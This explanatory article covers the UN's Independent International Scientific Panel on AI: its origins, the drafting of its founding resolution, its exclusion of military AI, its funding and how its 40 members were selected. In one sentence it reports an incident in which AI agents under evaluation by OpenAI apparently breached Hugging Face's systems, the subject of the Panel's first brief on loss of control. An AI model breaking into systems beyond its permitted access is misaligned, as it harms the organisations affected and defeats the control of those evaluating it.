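# The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

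## What is the Panel, and where did the idea come from?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a United Nations body of 40 experts who assess what research has established about the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military artificial intelligence (AI). Their assessments are for all governments. The General Assembly, the UN organ in which all 193 member states have one vote each, created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The members come from universities, companies, civil society and the technical community, and each serves in a personal capacity, not as a delegate of a country or an employer. They produce one report a year and may add thematic briefs, shorter papers on a single subject. The General Assembly asked them to synthesise and analyse existing research, so they do no new research. The Panel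 states in its *FAQ* that it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

The UN describes this last limit as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the members may tell governments that safeguards are falling behind the capabilities of AI systems, but not which law to pass in response.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected two Co-Chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly UN meeting where it presents its work. It plans to finish its next annual report in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In September 2026 it released its first thematic brief, announced under the headline *Key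 Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating the agents.

### What a scientific assessment body does

A scientific assessment body gathers the published studies on a question, judges how strong the evidence is and where researchers disagree, and reports the result to decision-makers who cannot read thousands of papers. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an organisation of 195 governments. Bulgaria's Ministry of Environment and Water explains in *About IPCC* that the IPCC reviews published literature and conducts no research of its own.

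Hundreds of scientists volunteer their time to write the IPCC's reports, according to an IPCC overview. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes the procedure. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected Bureau nominate experts, and the Bureau picks the authors from those nominees. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it. They then write a second draft and a short Summary for Policymakers, and experts and governments comment on both. The authors must consider every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' replies once the report is complete. In the report, the authors use a fixed vocabulary to express how confident they are in each key finding.

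Government delegates return at the end for a plenary session, where they go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line with the authors until the delegates agree on it. The authors are there to make sure that any change to the summary stays consistent with the underlying chapters. The IPCC (2024) calls this step "approval" and uses a lighter procedure, "acceptance", for the chapters themselves. In accepting a chapter, governments affirm that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, but they do not negotiate its sentences.

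The main attraction of line-by-line approval is that governments will find it hard to dismiss findings in a summary they have agreed to. The process is also slow. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). He adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A cycle of that length would be too long for AI, where a report can be out of date within months. The Panel reports every year, and governments do not approve any of its text.

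### The Advisory Body's diagnosis

The proposal that led to the Panel came from the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a temporary group that began work in October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and, like the Panel's members today, served in a personal capacity. The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The first of the report's seven recommendations was to create a scientific panel.

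The Advisory Body argued that the world had a "global governance deficit" in AI. Its most concrete evidence was a count of which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, among them the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Seven countries had joined all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western European group.

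These figures would be somewhat less stark with a different sample. Several of the seven initiatives came from groups with restricted membership, such as the G7, and the Advisory Body excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. But it is still fair to say that most governments had no seat in the forums where the countries that build AI were discussing its rules.

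Besides exclusion from meetings, the Advisory Body was concerned that governments lacked a common and trustworthy account of AI. Research was producing so much information that policymakers could not easily separate hype from reality, and this confusion favoured the large AI companies, which know far more about their own systems than anyone outside. The high cost of computing power had helped move fundamental research from universities to those companies, so commercial interests might decide which questions researchers studied. Scientists in different countries also shared too little with one another, so governments could misread each other's progress and intentions. No UN agency could provide a common account alone, because each dealt with AI only within its own field, such as education, telecommunications or labour.

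The Advisory Body proposed an independent panel of volunteer experts from many disciplines. The panel would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, identifying where scientists agreed and where more research was needed. It was meant to serve the world's scientists, whom it might encourage to do more research in public institutions; governments, for whom a yearly survey of risks would help set the agenda of talks; and the general public. The Advisory Body cited as precedents the IPCC, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, and IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. It thought the panel could draw inspiration from these bodies but warned against copying any of them directly, because it considered none perfectly suited to assessing AI.

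### From recommendation to resolution

On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its report, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a broader UN declaration, the Pact for the Future. In its chapter on AI, *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* (reproduced by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency), governments committed to establishing a multidisciplinary scientific panel on AI "within the United Nations", with balanced geographic representation, and to starting the Global Dialogue alongside it. They left almost all the details of how the panel would work to later negotiations, and asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to lead them.

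Leila Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the Panel the direct product of the Advisory Body's recommendation. The final report alone could not have persuaded anyone in three days, but the Advisory Body had released an interim report in December 2023. It also reported in the press release *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) that it had consulted more than 2,000 people from all regions. The Compact's negotiators certainly knew its work, because they referred to its recommendation for a global fund on AI in another paragraph.

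Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that followed, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, by the civil-society project CADE. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted the outcome without a vote as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning...* (2025), the founding resolution. The table compares the Advisory Body's proposal with what governments created.

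| | Advisory Body's proposal (2024) | Founding resolution (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 30–50 members at the start | 40 members |
| Duration | 3–5 years at first; the Secretary-General reviews any extension | Three-year terms for members; the General Assembly may decide on continuation at its review of the Compact |
| Outputs | Annual report, quarterly digests on AI and development, ad hoc reports on emerging issues | One annual summary report, with thematic briefs as the Panel deems necessary |
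| Subject | No exclusion of military AI | Non-military AI only |
| Direction | A steering committee sets the research agenda and reviews the outputs | Two Co-Chairs and up to three Vice-Chairs, whom the members elect |
| Independence | Independent operation, above all in findings and conclusions | Independence as a guiding principle, with continuing disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| Secretariat | A team from a new UN AI office and agencies such as ITU and UNESCO | Support from across the UN system, within existing resources |

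Governments chose a panel size in the middle of the proposed range, but they departed further from the proposal on outputs. The Advisory Body had wanted a quarterly digest on how AI could serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, with a preference for subjects that others might neglect. Governments dropped the quarterly requirement and the development theme. Briefs are now optional, and the members choose their topics. The first brief, on the Hugging Face incident, is much closer to the ad hoc reports on new risks that the Advisory Body had in mind than to a development digest.

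The founding resolution gives the General Assembly the power to appoint the Panel's members and decide whether to extend its life. Under the Advisory Body's proposal, the Secretary-General would have reviewed any extension. Governments also left out the proposed steering committee, so no separate group sets the members' agenda or reviews their drafts. Member states therefore have more say over the Panel's existence and membership than the Advisory Body suggested, while the experts have more control over the content. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after appointment. The Advisory Body had asked for independence but specified no such safeguard for the panel.

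Plans for the secretariat, the staff who organise the Panel's work, changed several times. The Advisory Body proposed a small AI office close to the Secretary-General. In the Compact, governments instead asked for a proposal for an office that would build on the existing Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology and coordinate digital matters across the UN. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (the Digital Office) now fills that role. According to Oweke, member states did not want to entrust the Panel's secretariat to it, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and donors. They preferred to draw on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN bodies that deal with the subject, and they named that group in the founding resolution. In practice, however, the Digital Office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO, which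 is fairly close to the Advisory Body's original proposal. The Panel says that the secretariat enables the scientific work but does not direct it.

### How the Panel differs from the International AI Safety Report

Readers can easily confuse the Panel's reports with the *International AI Safety Report*, partly because Bengio also chairs the latter. The safety report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. The UK government commissioned it, as the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) notes, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the UN, nominated experts to advise on it. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a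 wide variety of tasks, and only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what such systems can do. The Panel has a broader remit, which includes benefits as well as risks, and specialised systems as well as general ones. The safety report's first edition, in January 2025, also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but the second dropped those topics, partly to complement the Panel's work. Two of the Panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers to the 2026 safety report.

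### The Panel's case for its own distinctness

Another international assessment was already in print. In its preliminary report, the Panel gives three reasons why governments needed a second: the Panel's place in the UN, its permanence and its scientific character. It considers the work of other expert groups valuable but limited by geography, sector or a lack of continuity.

It starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks on this scale. It cites *Governing AI for Humanity* and the Global Digital Compact as support, but both are UN documents, so they are not fully independent evidence. The UN's membership is a stronger argument, because the Panel presents its reports to a forum open to every member state, including the 118 that had joined none of the initiatives the Advisory Body counted.

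The Panel calls itself the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. This seems right, since the Advisory Body finished its work in 2024 and the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board gives internal advice across all the sciences. But "standing" somewhat overstates the Panel's permanence, because the General Assembly may reconsider its mandate as early as 2027, before the first members' terms end in February 2029. Outside the UN, the *International AI Safety Report* also assesses AI and has already appeared twice.

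The last reason is that the Panel's mandate is scientific, not political. Its members record evidence, agreement, disagreement and urgent gaps in knowledge, and leave policy choices to governments. The Panel expects this to make its findings comparable across regions and resilient to political cycles. The scientific mandate separates it from the Advisory Body, which gave policy advice, and from the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy. It separates the Panel less clearly from the *International AI Safety Report*, which also makes no specific policy recommendations and whose writers had full discretion over its content. The clearer difference is that the Panel has a mandate from the whole General Assembly and needs no government's approval for what it writes. The safety report doesn't need government approval either, but it has no mandate from the UN's full membership. The IPCC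 has the backing of nearly every government, but it must negotiate its summaries with them.

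## What may the Panel do, and how did governments settle its terms?

Governments took eight months to agree on the Panel's terms, which fill about a page of the founding resolution. Besides producing its annual report and thematic briefs, the Panel may set up working groups and consult outside experts. Governments added the ban on policy recommendations and the exclusion of military AI only in June 2025, more than halfway through the talks.

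### From the zero draft to the final text

Consultations began on 17 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). The co-facilitators, the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, collected the first round of ideas in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) at the end of February. On 19 March they issued a "zero draft", the UN's term for a first text not yet agreed by anyone. Governments went through it in five meetings before the first revision came out on 15 May. Three more revisions followed by mid-July.

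Companies, academics and civil society had much less access. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, says they were invited twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. This matches the official timeline, which lists a consultation with outside groups on 18 February and an information session on 2 April. Outside groups could also send written comments in February.

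On 17 July, the two co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put Revision 4 under a "silence procedure", meaning that the text would count as agreed unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. A government probably objected. The United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), from August, includes a fifth revision whose file name is dated 1 August, and the text governments finally adopted differs from Revision 4 in several places.

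The table shows how the main clauses on the Panel changed. Its source for the zero draft is ICC (2025), a commentary in which the International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reproduced the draft's operative paragraphs (the numbered ones that contain the decisions). Its sources for the later versions are the second, third and fourth revisions of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*.

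| Clause | Zero draft (19 March) | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 (24 June) | Revision 4 (17 July) and adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Same | Same |
| Method | Assessments, "including by undertaking analysis" | Synthesis and analysis of existing research | Same | Same |
| Policy advice | No restriction | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Same | Same |
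| Military AI | Nothing in the operative paragraphs | Preamble describes the Global Digital Compact as non-military | Resolution concerns non-military AI only | Limit extends to the Panel's activities |
| Working groups | An Expert Committee creates them and invites outsiders | No mention | As needed; informal consultation of outsiders | Same |
| Sessions with the General Assembly | None | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year, with the Panel's Co-Chairs |
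| Secretariat | Draws on the Digital Office, ITU and UNESCO | Support "within existing resources"; no agency named | Adds the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | Same |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary and public | Same |

### What the Panel may study

In the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly asks for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. The mandate in the February paper was wider and also included AI's capabilities, "horizon scanning" (looking ahead to where the technology is going), early warnings about fast-moving developments, and the Panel's own research into gaps in countries' capacity to use AI. The zero draft omitted horizon scanning and early warnings. Capabilities had disappeared by May, judging by the summary of Revision 1 in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel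 on AI* (2025).

Losing the word "capabilities" probably made little difference. To assess the risk that a model will help criminals write malware, for example, the Panel must first ask how well the model writes malware, and its first report does cover capabilities. The members have also been able to react to events despite the loss of early warnings. Their first thematic brief dealt with an incident from the same summer.

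The restriction to existing research matters more. The members cannot run tests on a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) or commission a survey. If nobody has studied how AI tutors affect pupils in rural schools, the Panel may report the gap but not do the study itself. The Panel also depends on what others choose to study. Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that industry pays for much AI research, and he thinks this pushes researchers towards commercial applications and away from AI's effects on society. The word "analysing" does give the members some freedom to compare results across studies, or to judge which of two conflicting findings has better support.

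ICC asked for this restriction in its comments on the zero draft. It found "undertaking analysis" too loose and wanted the text to say that the Panel would do no new research but would distil existing knowledge, including work by the OECD and AI safety institutes. It also proposed deleting a phrase that asked the Panel to identify "model biases", because it found the meaning unclear. The final text is close to what ICC wanted on both points, but ICC's comments may not be the reason, since the zero draft already described the annual report as a synthesis of research trends. Governments did not add a reference to intellectual property, which ICC had also requested.

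Governments also asked the Panel for a single summary report each year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", which literally means that the briefs are part of the annual report. The members have read the clause more broadly and released their first brief separately, two months after the preliminary report. Governments probably intended this broader reading, since Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, also understands the briefs as a way to inform the public between annual reports.

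CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) points out that the co-facilitators added the word "non-prescriptive" in Revision 2. Revision 1 had required only that the report be relevant to policy. The published drafts don't show who asked for the addition. The United States is a plausible candidate because its delegate insisted at the adoption that the Panel was "non-binding" and rejected "undue influence" by global bodies over AI governance, but many other governments could also have wanted the word added.

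Governments did not define "non-prescriptive", so the Panel's members must decide where a finding ends and a recommendation begins. Suppose several studies found that independent tests before release catch dangerous flaws that companies' own tests miss. The Panel could report this and compare countries that require such tests with countries that do not, but it could not urge governments to require them. Most readers would conclude themselves that governments should, so the rule may restrict the Panel's phrasing more than its influence.

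### The exclusion of military AI

The military exclusion became stricter with each draft from June onwards. Revision 2 mentioned the "non-military domain" only in the preamble, to describe the Global Digital Compact, so one could still have argued that the limit applied to that earlier agreement and not to the Panel. In Revision 3 the co-facilitators applied the limit to the resolution itself, which "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. Under that wording, the Panel could still have chosen to study military AI. Revision 4 closed this gap by extending the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and governments adopted this version almost word for word.

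Neither the drafts nor the co-facilitators' letters identify the governments behind these changes. At the adoption, only Russia discussed the exclusion at length. Its delegate stressed that the Panel's work should be "strictly limited" to the non-military domain because other forums already dealt with the main military questions. He named the UN Disarmament Commission and the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Both are meetings of government representatives, and neither provides regular assessments of military AI research by independent scientists, as the Panel does for civilian AI.

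Civil-society groups saw a different problem. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), written while Revision 2 was under discussion, warned that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications. Much AI is dual-use. The same image-recognition software can sort parcels or pick out targets, and a language model that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone design a poison.

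In its preliminary report, the Panel sets aside chemical and biological misuse in the military domain but discusses misuse by non-state actors. It therefore draws the line according to who uses a system and for what purpose. For example, if a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the Panel may assess the danger that a terrorist group will use the model, but not the danger that an army's weapons programme will, even though the technical evidence on what the model can do is the same in both cases.

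This reading fits the final wording, which excludes only AI "for military purposes", not every technology with a military use. It also partly answers Global Partners Digital's concern, since the Panel can still examine the civilian uses of a dual-use system. But the Panel's account of risk cannot cover how AI changes what a state's armed forces can do, even though those forces usually have more money, expertise and equipment than a terrorist group.

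### How much say should governments have?

According to Oweke, the most contentious question about independence was how free the Panel should be from governments. He writes that developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and a greater role in nominating experts. The global North (the richer countries) "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Most governments agreed, though, that the Panel needed protection from the big technology companies.

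Oweke isn't a neutral witness, because he negotiated for the bloc of 134 developing countries. No equally detailed account from a Northern negotiator is available, but delegations' statements on the day of the adoption help to check his. They appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software.

Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the Panel's scientific independence had been the EU's priority "since the beginning". It called the process "tougher than expected" and said the EU was not entirely satisfied with the result. The United Kingdom wanted members to act independently of governments and warned that the limit of two members per nationality must not become a national entitlement to seats. Both statements fit Oweke's description of what the North wanted, but neither delegation would have called its position opposition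 to developing countries, and the UK expressly supported broad representation for them.

On the other side, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The written version of the statement, Group of 77 (2025), lists "meaningful participation in nomination processes" and the continuity of both bodies "under a strong intergovernmental framework" among the bloc's priorities. Iran went further in its own statement, insisting that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of member states" and regretting that the bloc's request for a "plenary mechanism" to engage with the Panel had been largely ignored.

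The link that developing countries wanted may have been stronger than Oweke suggests. The best evidence is Revision 1, which contained a plenary of this kind. As CADE describes it, the "Plenary on AI" would have been a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly. It would have met twice a year, elected half of a 20-member committee to appoint the Panel, discussed the Panel's work and provided input. This is weaker than the line-by-line approval that governments have in the IPCC, but it goes beyond administrative guidance, because governments could have commented on the substance of the work through a standing body with a role in appointments. However, the plenary that developing countries requested may have differed from the one in this draft.

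In Revision 2, the co-facilitators replaced the Plenary with one session a year between the Panel and the General Assembly "to hear views". In the covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) described the draft as a mixture of governments' edits and "bridging proposals" on points where governments disagreed. The developing countries did not accept the annual session as a substitute. Global Partners Digital reported that by 17 June the Group of 77 and China had declared that they could not support the draft.

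Revision 3 followed a week later and gave developing countries some of what they wanted. It raised the number of sessions with the General Assembly to up to two a year, promised "balanced geographic representation" on the Panel and added a long paragraph on the bloc's stated first priority, helping countries build their capacity to use AI. After Revision 4, governments also restored a reference to nominations by member states that the co-facilitators had just deleted. Developing countries did not, however, get a body of their own to guide the Panel.

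The sessions with the General Assembly give governments a weak channel for influence. Delegates may tell the Co-Chairs what they think of the Panel's work and what it should study next, but the resolution doesn't oblige the Panel's members to act on these views. Northern governments accepted this channel, so Oweke's claim that the North opposed "any" channel isn't quite right as a description of their final position.

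In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, the academics Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) had proposed a middle way, in which a council of 40 member states would sit alongside a smaller committee of scientists with no direct ties to governments or industry. The scientists would draft the annual report. The council could change the report's wording only by a two-thirds majority, and would approve the whole report by the same majority if it could not reach consensus. A government that disagreed with a passage could add a dissenting footnote but could not block the report alone.

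They argued that governments will publicise and use a report more readily if they helped shape it, and that majority voting avoids the long search for unanimity that slows the IPCC. They seem right about speed, but a two-thirds majority could rewrite an accurate finding that most governments dislike, whereas under unanimity a single government could defend it. Negotiators gave governments no vote on the text.

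A related dispute was over what governments should do after hearing from the Panel. Developing countries wanted a "clear outcome" from the Global Dialogue, and Iran wanted a negotiated one every two years. ICC preferred a forum that did not get drawn into "negotiations over wording of text". Revision 1 provided for a General Assembly declaration on AI governance, Revision 2 for only a chapter in the coming review of the Compact, and Revision 3 for a separate General Assembly resolution, which CADE reports was contentious. Revision 4 again provided for a negotiated declaration, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

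Under the weaker terms that governments adopted, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, and these will feed into the review. CADE considers this the biggest change between Revision 4 and the adopted text. The United States thought even common understandings were unnecessary. The Panel's findings may well inform the consultations, but no government has to negotiate a binding text based on them.

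### Who does the work, and who pays?

CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the two-tier Panel that the co-facilitators planned in the zero draft. An Expert Committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General, would choose the research areas, set up working groups and oversee every publication. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups, to contribute to the work that the experts led. From Revision 1 onwards, the text provided for a single Panel of 40, whose members have equal standing apart from the elected chairs.

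Revision 2 removed the working groups and Revision 3 restored them, a change that Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists among that draft's main additions. The zero draft had let outside experts "engage with the working groups", but the new clause gave them a smaller role, saying that the Panel may "consult informally" with such experts. ICC had hoped that the working groups would represent all sectors equally, and the UK told the General Assembly that it wanted them to "draw in specialist knowledge".

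Members can informally ask a virologist to check a paragraph on pathogens. It is less clear whether the virologist could join the working group and write the paragraph. If outside experts cannot draft text, the 40 part-time members must cover all of non-military AI themselves, while the IPCC has hundreds of authors for a subject that changes more slowly.

The Panel also has little guaranteed money. From Revision 2 onwards, governments asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", which means UN offices are expected to do the work with the staff and budgets they already have. Just before the adoption, a UN official estimated that some of the new activities for the Panel and the Dialogue would together cost $12,800 in 2025 and $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026, too little to pay for much of a permanent staff.

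These estimates left out travel and daily allowances, and the official could not price most of the meetings until their place, date and format were decided. The UN Secretariat might also ask governments for extra money for 2026, he said, so "within existing resources" did not rule out new funds. But he warned that carrying out the resolution would depend on how much cash the UN had, including from donors. The UK regretted that governments had to decide without knowing the full cost.

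Donors therefore matter a good deal. The resolution encourages voluntary contributions from states, companies, financial institutions and foundations, and the Secretariat assumed these contributions would pay for members' travel. Without them, a member from a poor country might be unable to attend meetings in person. Support can also come in kind, as when Spain offered in February 2026 to host the Panel's first in-person meeting.

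From Revision 3 onwards, contributions have to be public "in the interest of full transparency". This improves on the zero draft, which would have allowed an AI company to help pay for the Panel without telling anyone. The safeguard is still modest, because governments did not limit how much one donor may give or exclude companies whose products the Panel assesses.

### What governments left out

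The founding resolution contains no rules of procedure. It does not specify whether members adopt a report by consensus or by majority, whether a member who disagrees may publish a minority view, or who reviews drafts. Members must disclose their interests, but the resolution does not assign anyone to assess these disclosures and sets out no consequences. For example, it has no rule on whether a member who owns shares in a company the Panel is writing about must step aside.

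In the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides such matters. Oweke argues that governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles for the Panel and so "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency". In his view, this leaves the Co-Chairs and Vice-Chairs to both determine the rules and administer them, without guidance from governments. He thinks this is a lot to ask of scattered experts who meet mainly online, most of whom do not know how the UN works.

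The drafting history partly supports him. The zero draft had 23 operative paragraphs and Revision 2 had 11. CADE noted at the time that Revision 2 gave fewer details on both the Panel and the Dialogue. The co-facilitators cut the two committees, the Plenary and the appointment committee within about three months. The simplest explanation is that they removed what governments could not agree on.

However, this explains the missing institutions better than the missing procedures. The zero draft, written before most of the bargaining, also lacked a voting rule for reports and a process for handling conflicts of interest. It only tasked the Expert Committee with overseeing outputs. So the co-facilitators may have intended from the start for the experts to work out the details.

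Some governments also saw an advantage in this. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the UK urged them to "agree between themselves" how to write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). A government that wants scientists to be independent has good reason to let them write their own rules, but then nobody outside the Panel is responsible for making sure the rules are adequate.

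### The adoption in August 2025

On 26 August 2025 the President of the General Assembly asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the draft, and when no one objected, he declared it adopted. This is how the UN adopts a text without a vote. Governments can let a text pass this way without approving of its content, and they often state their reservations immediately afterwards.

Argentina did not force a vote, but it "disassociated" itself from the entire resolution, putting on record that it did not share the decision. Its delegate explained that Argentina had already rejected the Pact for the Future, from which the Panel came. Rahimi-Midani's statement that all 193 member states reached consensus is therefore somewhat too strong. The Group of 77 and China joined the consensus but warned the others not to mistake their flexibility for willingness to give up their core priorities.

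The United States took a more mixed position. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for "ably steering this text to consensus" and accepted the Panel as an independent, non-binding scientific process. She rejected "global governance" and "technocratic control" of AI, and warned that broad regulation stifles innovation and makes censorship more likely. The United States disassociated itself from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals in paragraph 4 and to gender in paragraphs 1 and 3, but not from the creation of the Panel.

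The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* (2025) describes the resolution as "sponsored by the United States" and co-sponsored by 123 countries, but UN records contradict this. The library entry for the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), lists the President of the General Assembly as its submitter, and nobody at the meeting mentioned an American sponsor. The Global Solutions Initiative may have confused the text with resolution 78/265, a General Assembly resolution on AI from March 2024 that the United States did lead.

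The mistake matters because it would make a hardening of the American position look like a complete reversal. The United States tolerated the Panel in August 2025 without championing it. In February 2026 it called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and voted against appointing its members.

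## How were the 40 members chosen?

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, picked 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed all of them in one vote on 12 February 2026. Governments had set this procedure in the founding resolution, after dropping an earlier plan for an appointment committee, some of whose members they would have elected. The appointment came less than six months after the resolution.

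### The criteria and the open call

In the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to publish selection criteria, hold an open call and recommend 40 people. He had to judge candidates on their expertise in AI and related fields and their interdisciplinary perspective, and balance the group by geography and gender. He also had to take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to government nominees. Each candidate had to disclose conflicts of interest and commit to taking a substantial part in the Panel's meetings, drafting and reviewing.

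The only strict limits were that no more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation and that UN employees could not serve. Governments did not rank the other criteria, so Guterres had to decide, for example, whether to choose an eminent specialist from a well-represented region or a less eminent one from a region with few strong candidates. He had to give governments' nominees "due consideration" but did not have to accept them.

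The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) invited specialists who work on AI itself (from language models to robotics and safety), apply it in fields such as medicine, agriculture or transport, or study its effects on society, the economy, the environment and law. Applicants had to complete a form and send a CV of at most three pages, in English. Anyone who did not do both was ineligible, so government nominees still had to apply.

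Members are unpaid. This probably favoured people whose employers, such as universities or large companies, would give them paid time for the work, over independent researchers and the staff of small charities. The Panel still reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat.

### What is not public about the review

On the day of the appointment, Guterres said that the members had come through an "independent review" by ITU, the Digital Office and UNESCO. His statement, published by the United Nations as *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, did not describe the method. All three reviewers belong to the UN system and now provide staff for the Panel's secretariat, so the review was not independent of the UN. Guterres may have meant that the reviewers worked separately from one another,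 or without instructions from governments.

According to the Panel's own account, reviewers assessed all candidates on merit, and the final selection then also took account of disciplines, geography, gender, levels of development and governments' nominations. This suggests that reviewers first identified well-qualified people and someone then chose a balanced group from among them. That would be sensible, but it would give whoever chose the group a great deal of discretion, since the 2,600 applications probably included several hundred from well-qualified people.

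The UN has not said publicly how the reviewers scored applications, how many people were shortlisted, whether they were interviewed, or who decided between the finalists. It also has not said how many applicants were nominated by governments or how many of those were selected. At least one government nominee may have been selected, because Ukraine's delegate later described the Russian member as Russia's nominee.

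Members' disclosures of interests are not public either. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (July 2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticised the lack of individual declarations. Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that first proposed the Panel, so the criticism came partly from someone sympathetic to the project. Governments had required every nomination to include the candidate's disclosure, but it is unclear whether delegations could read the disclosures before voting.

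Some secrecy is normal in recruitment. Naming the 2,560 unsuccessful applicants would embarrass many of them and deter others from applying next time. But the UN could publish its scoring method, or the number of government nominees on the final list, without identifying anyone who was turned down.

Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told reporters that the candidates were chosen for their globally recognised expertise in AI, and that geographical representation and gender balance also played a part (Lennon, 2026, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*). Delegations then had eight days before the vote. All 40 terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Because the terms are not staggered, the General Assembly could replace the entire Panel at once if it continues the Panel beyond that date.

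### Nationality and place of work

The limit of two applies separately to nationality and to affiliation. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists people from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two nationals each, and the other 34 countries have one. Two employers have also reached the limit. Adji Bousso Dieng, from Senegal, and Aleksandra Korolova, from Latvia, are at Princeton University. Mennatallah El-Assady, from Egypt, and Bernhard Schölkopf, from Germany, are at ETH Zurich.

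Dieng and Korolova both work in the United States, but neither counts towards the limit on Americans, which is based on nationality. Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder fill that limit, so a third American would have been ineligible even if she worked abroad. Without the separate limit on affiliation, a multinational company could have had five employees of different nationalities on the Panel.

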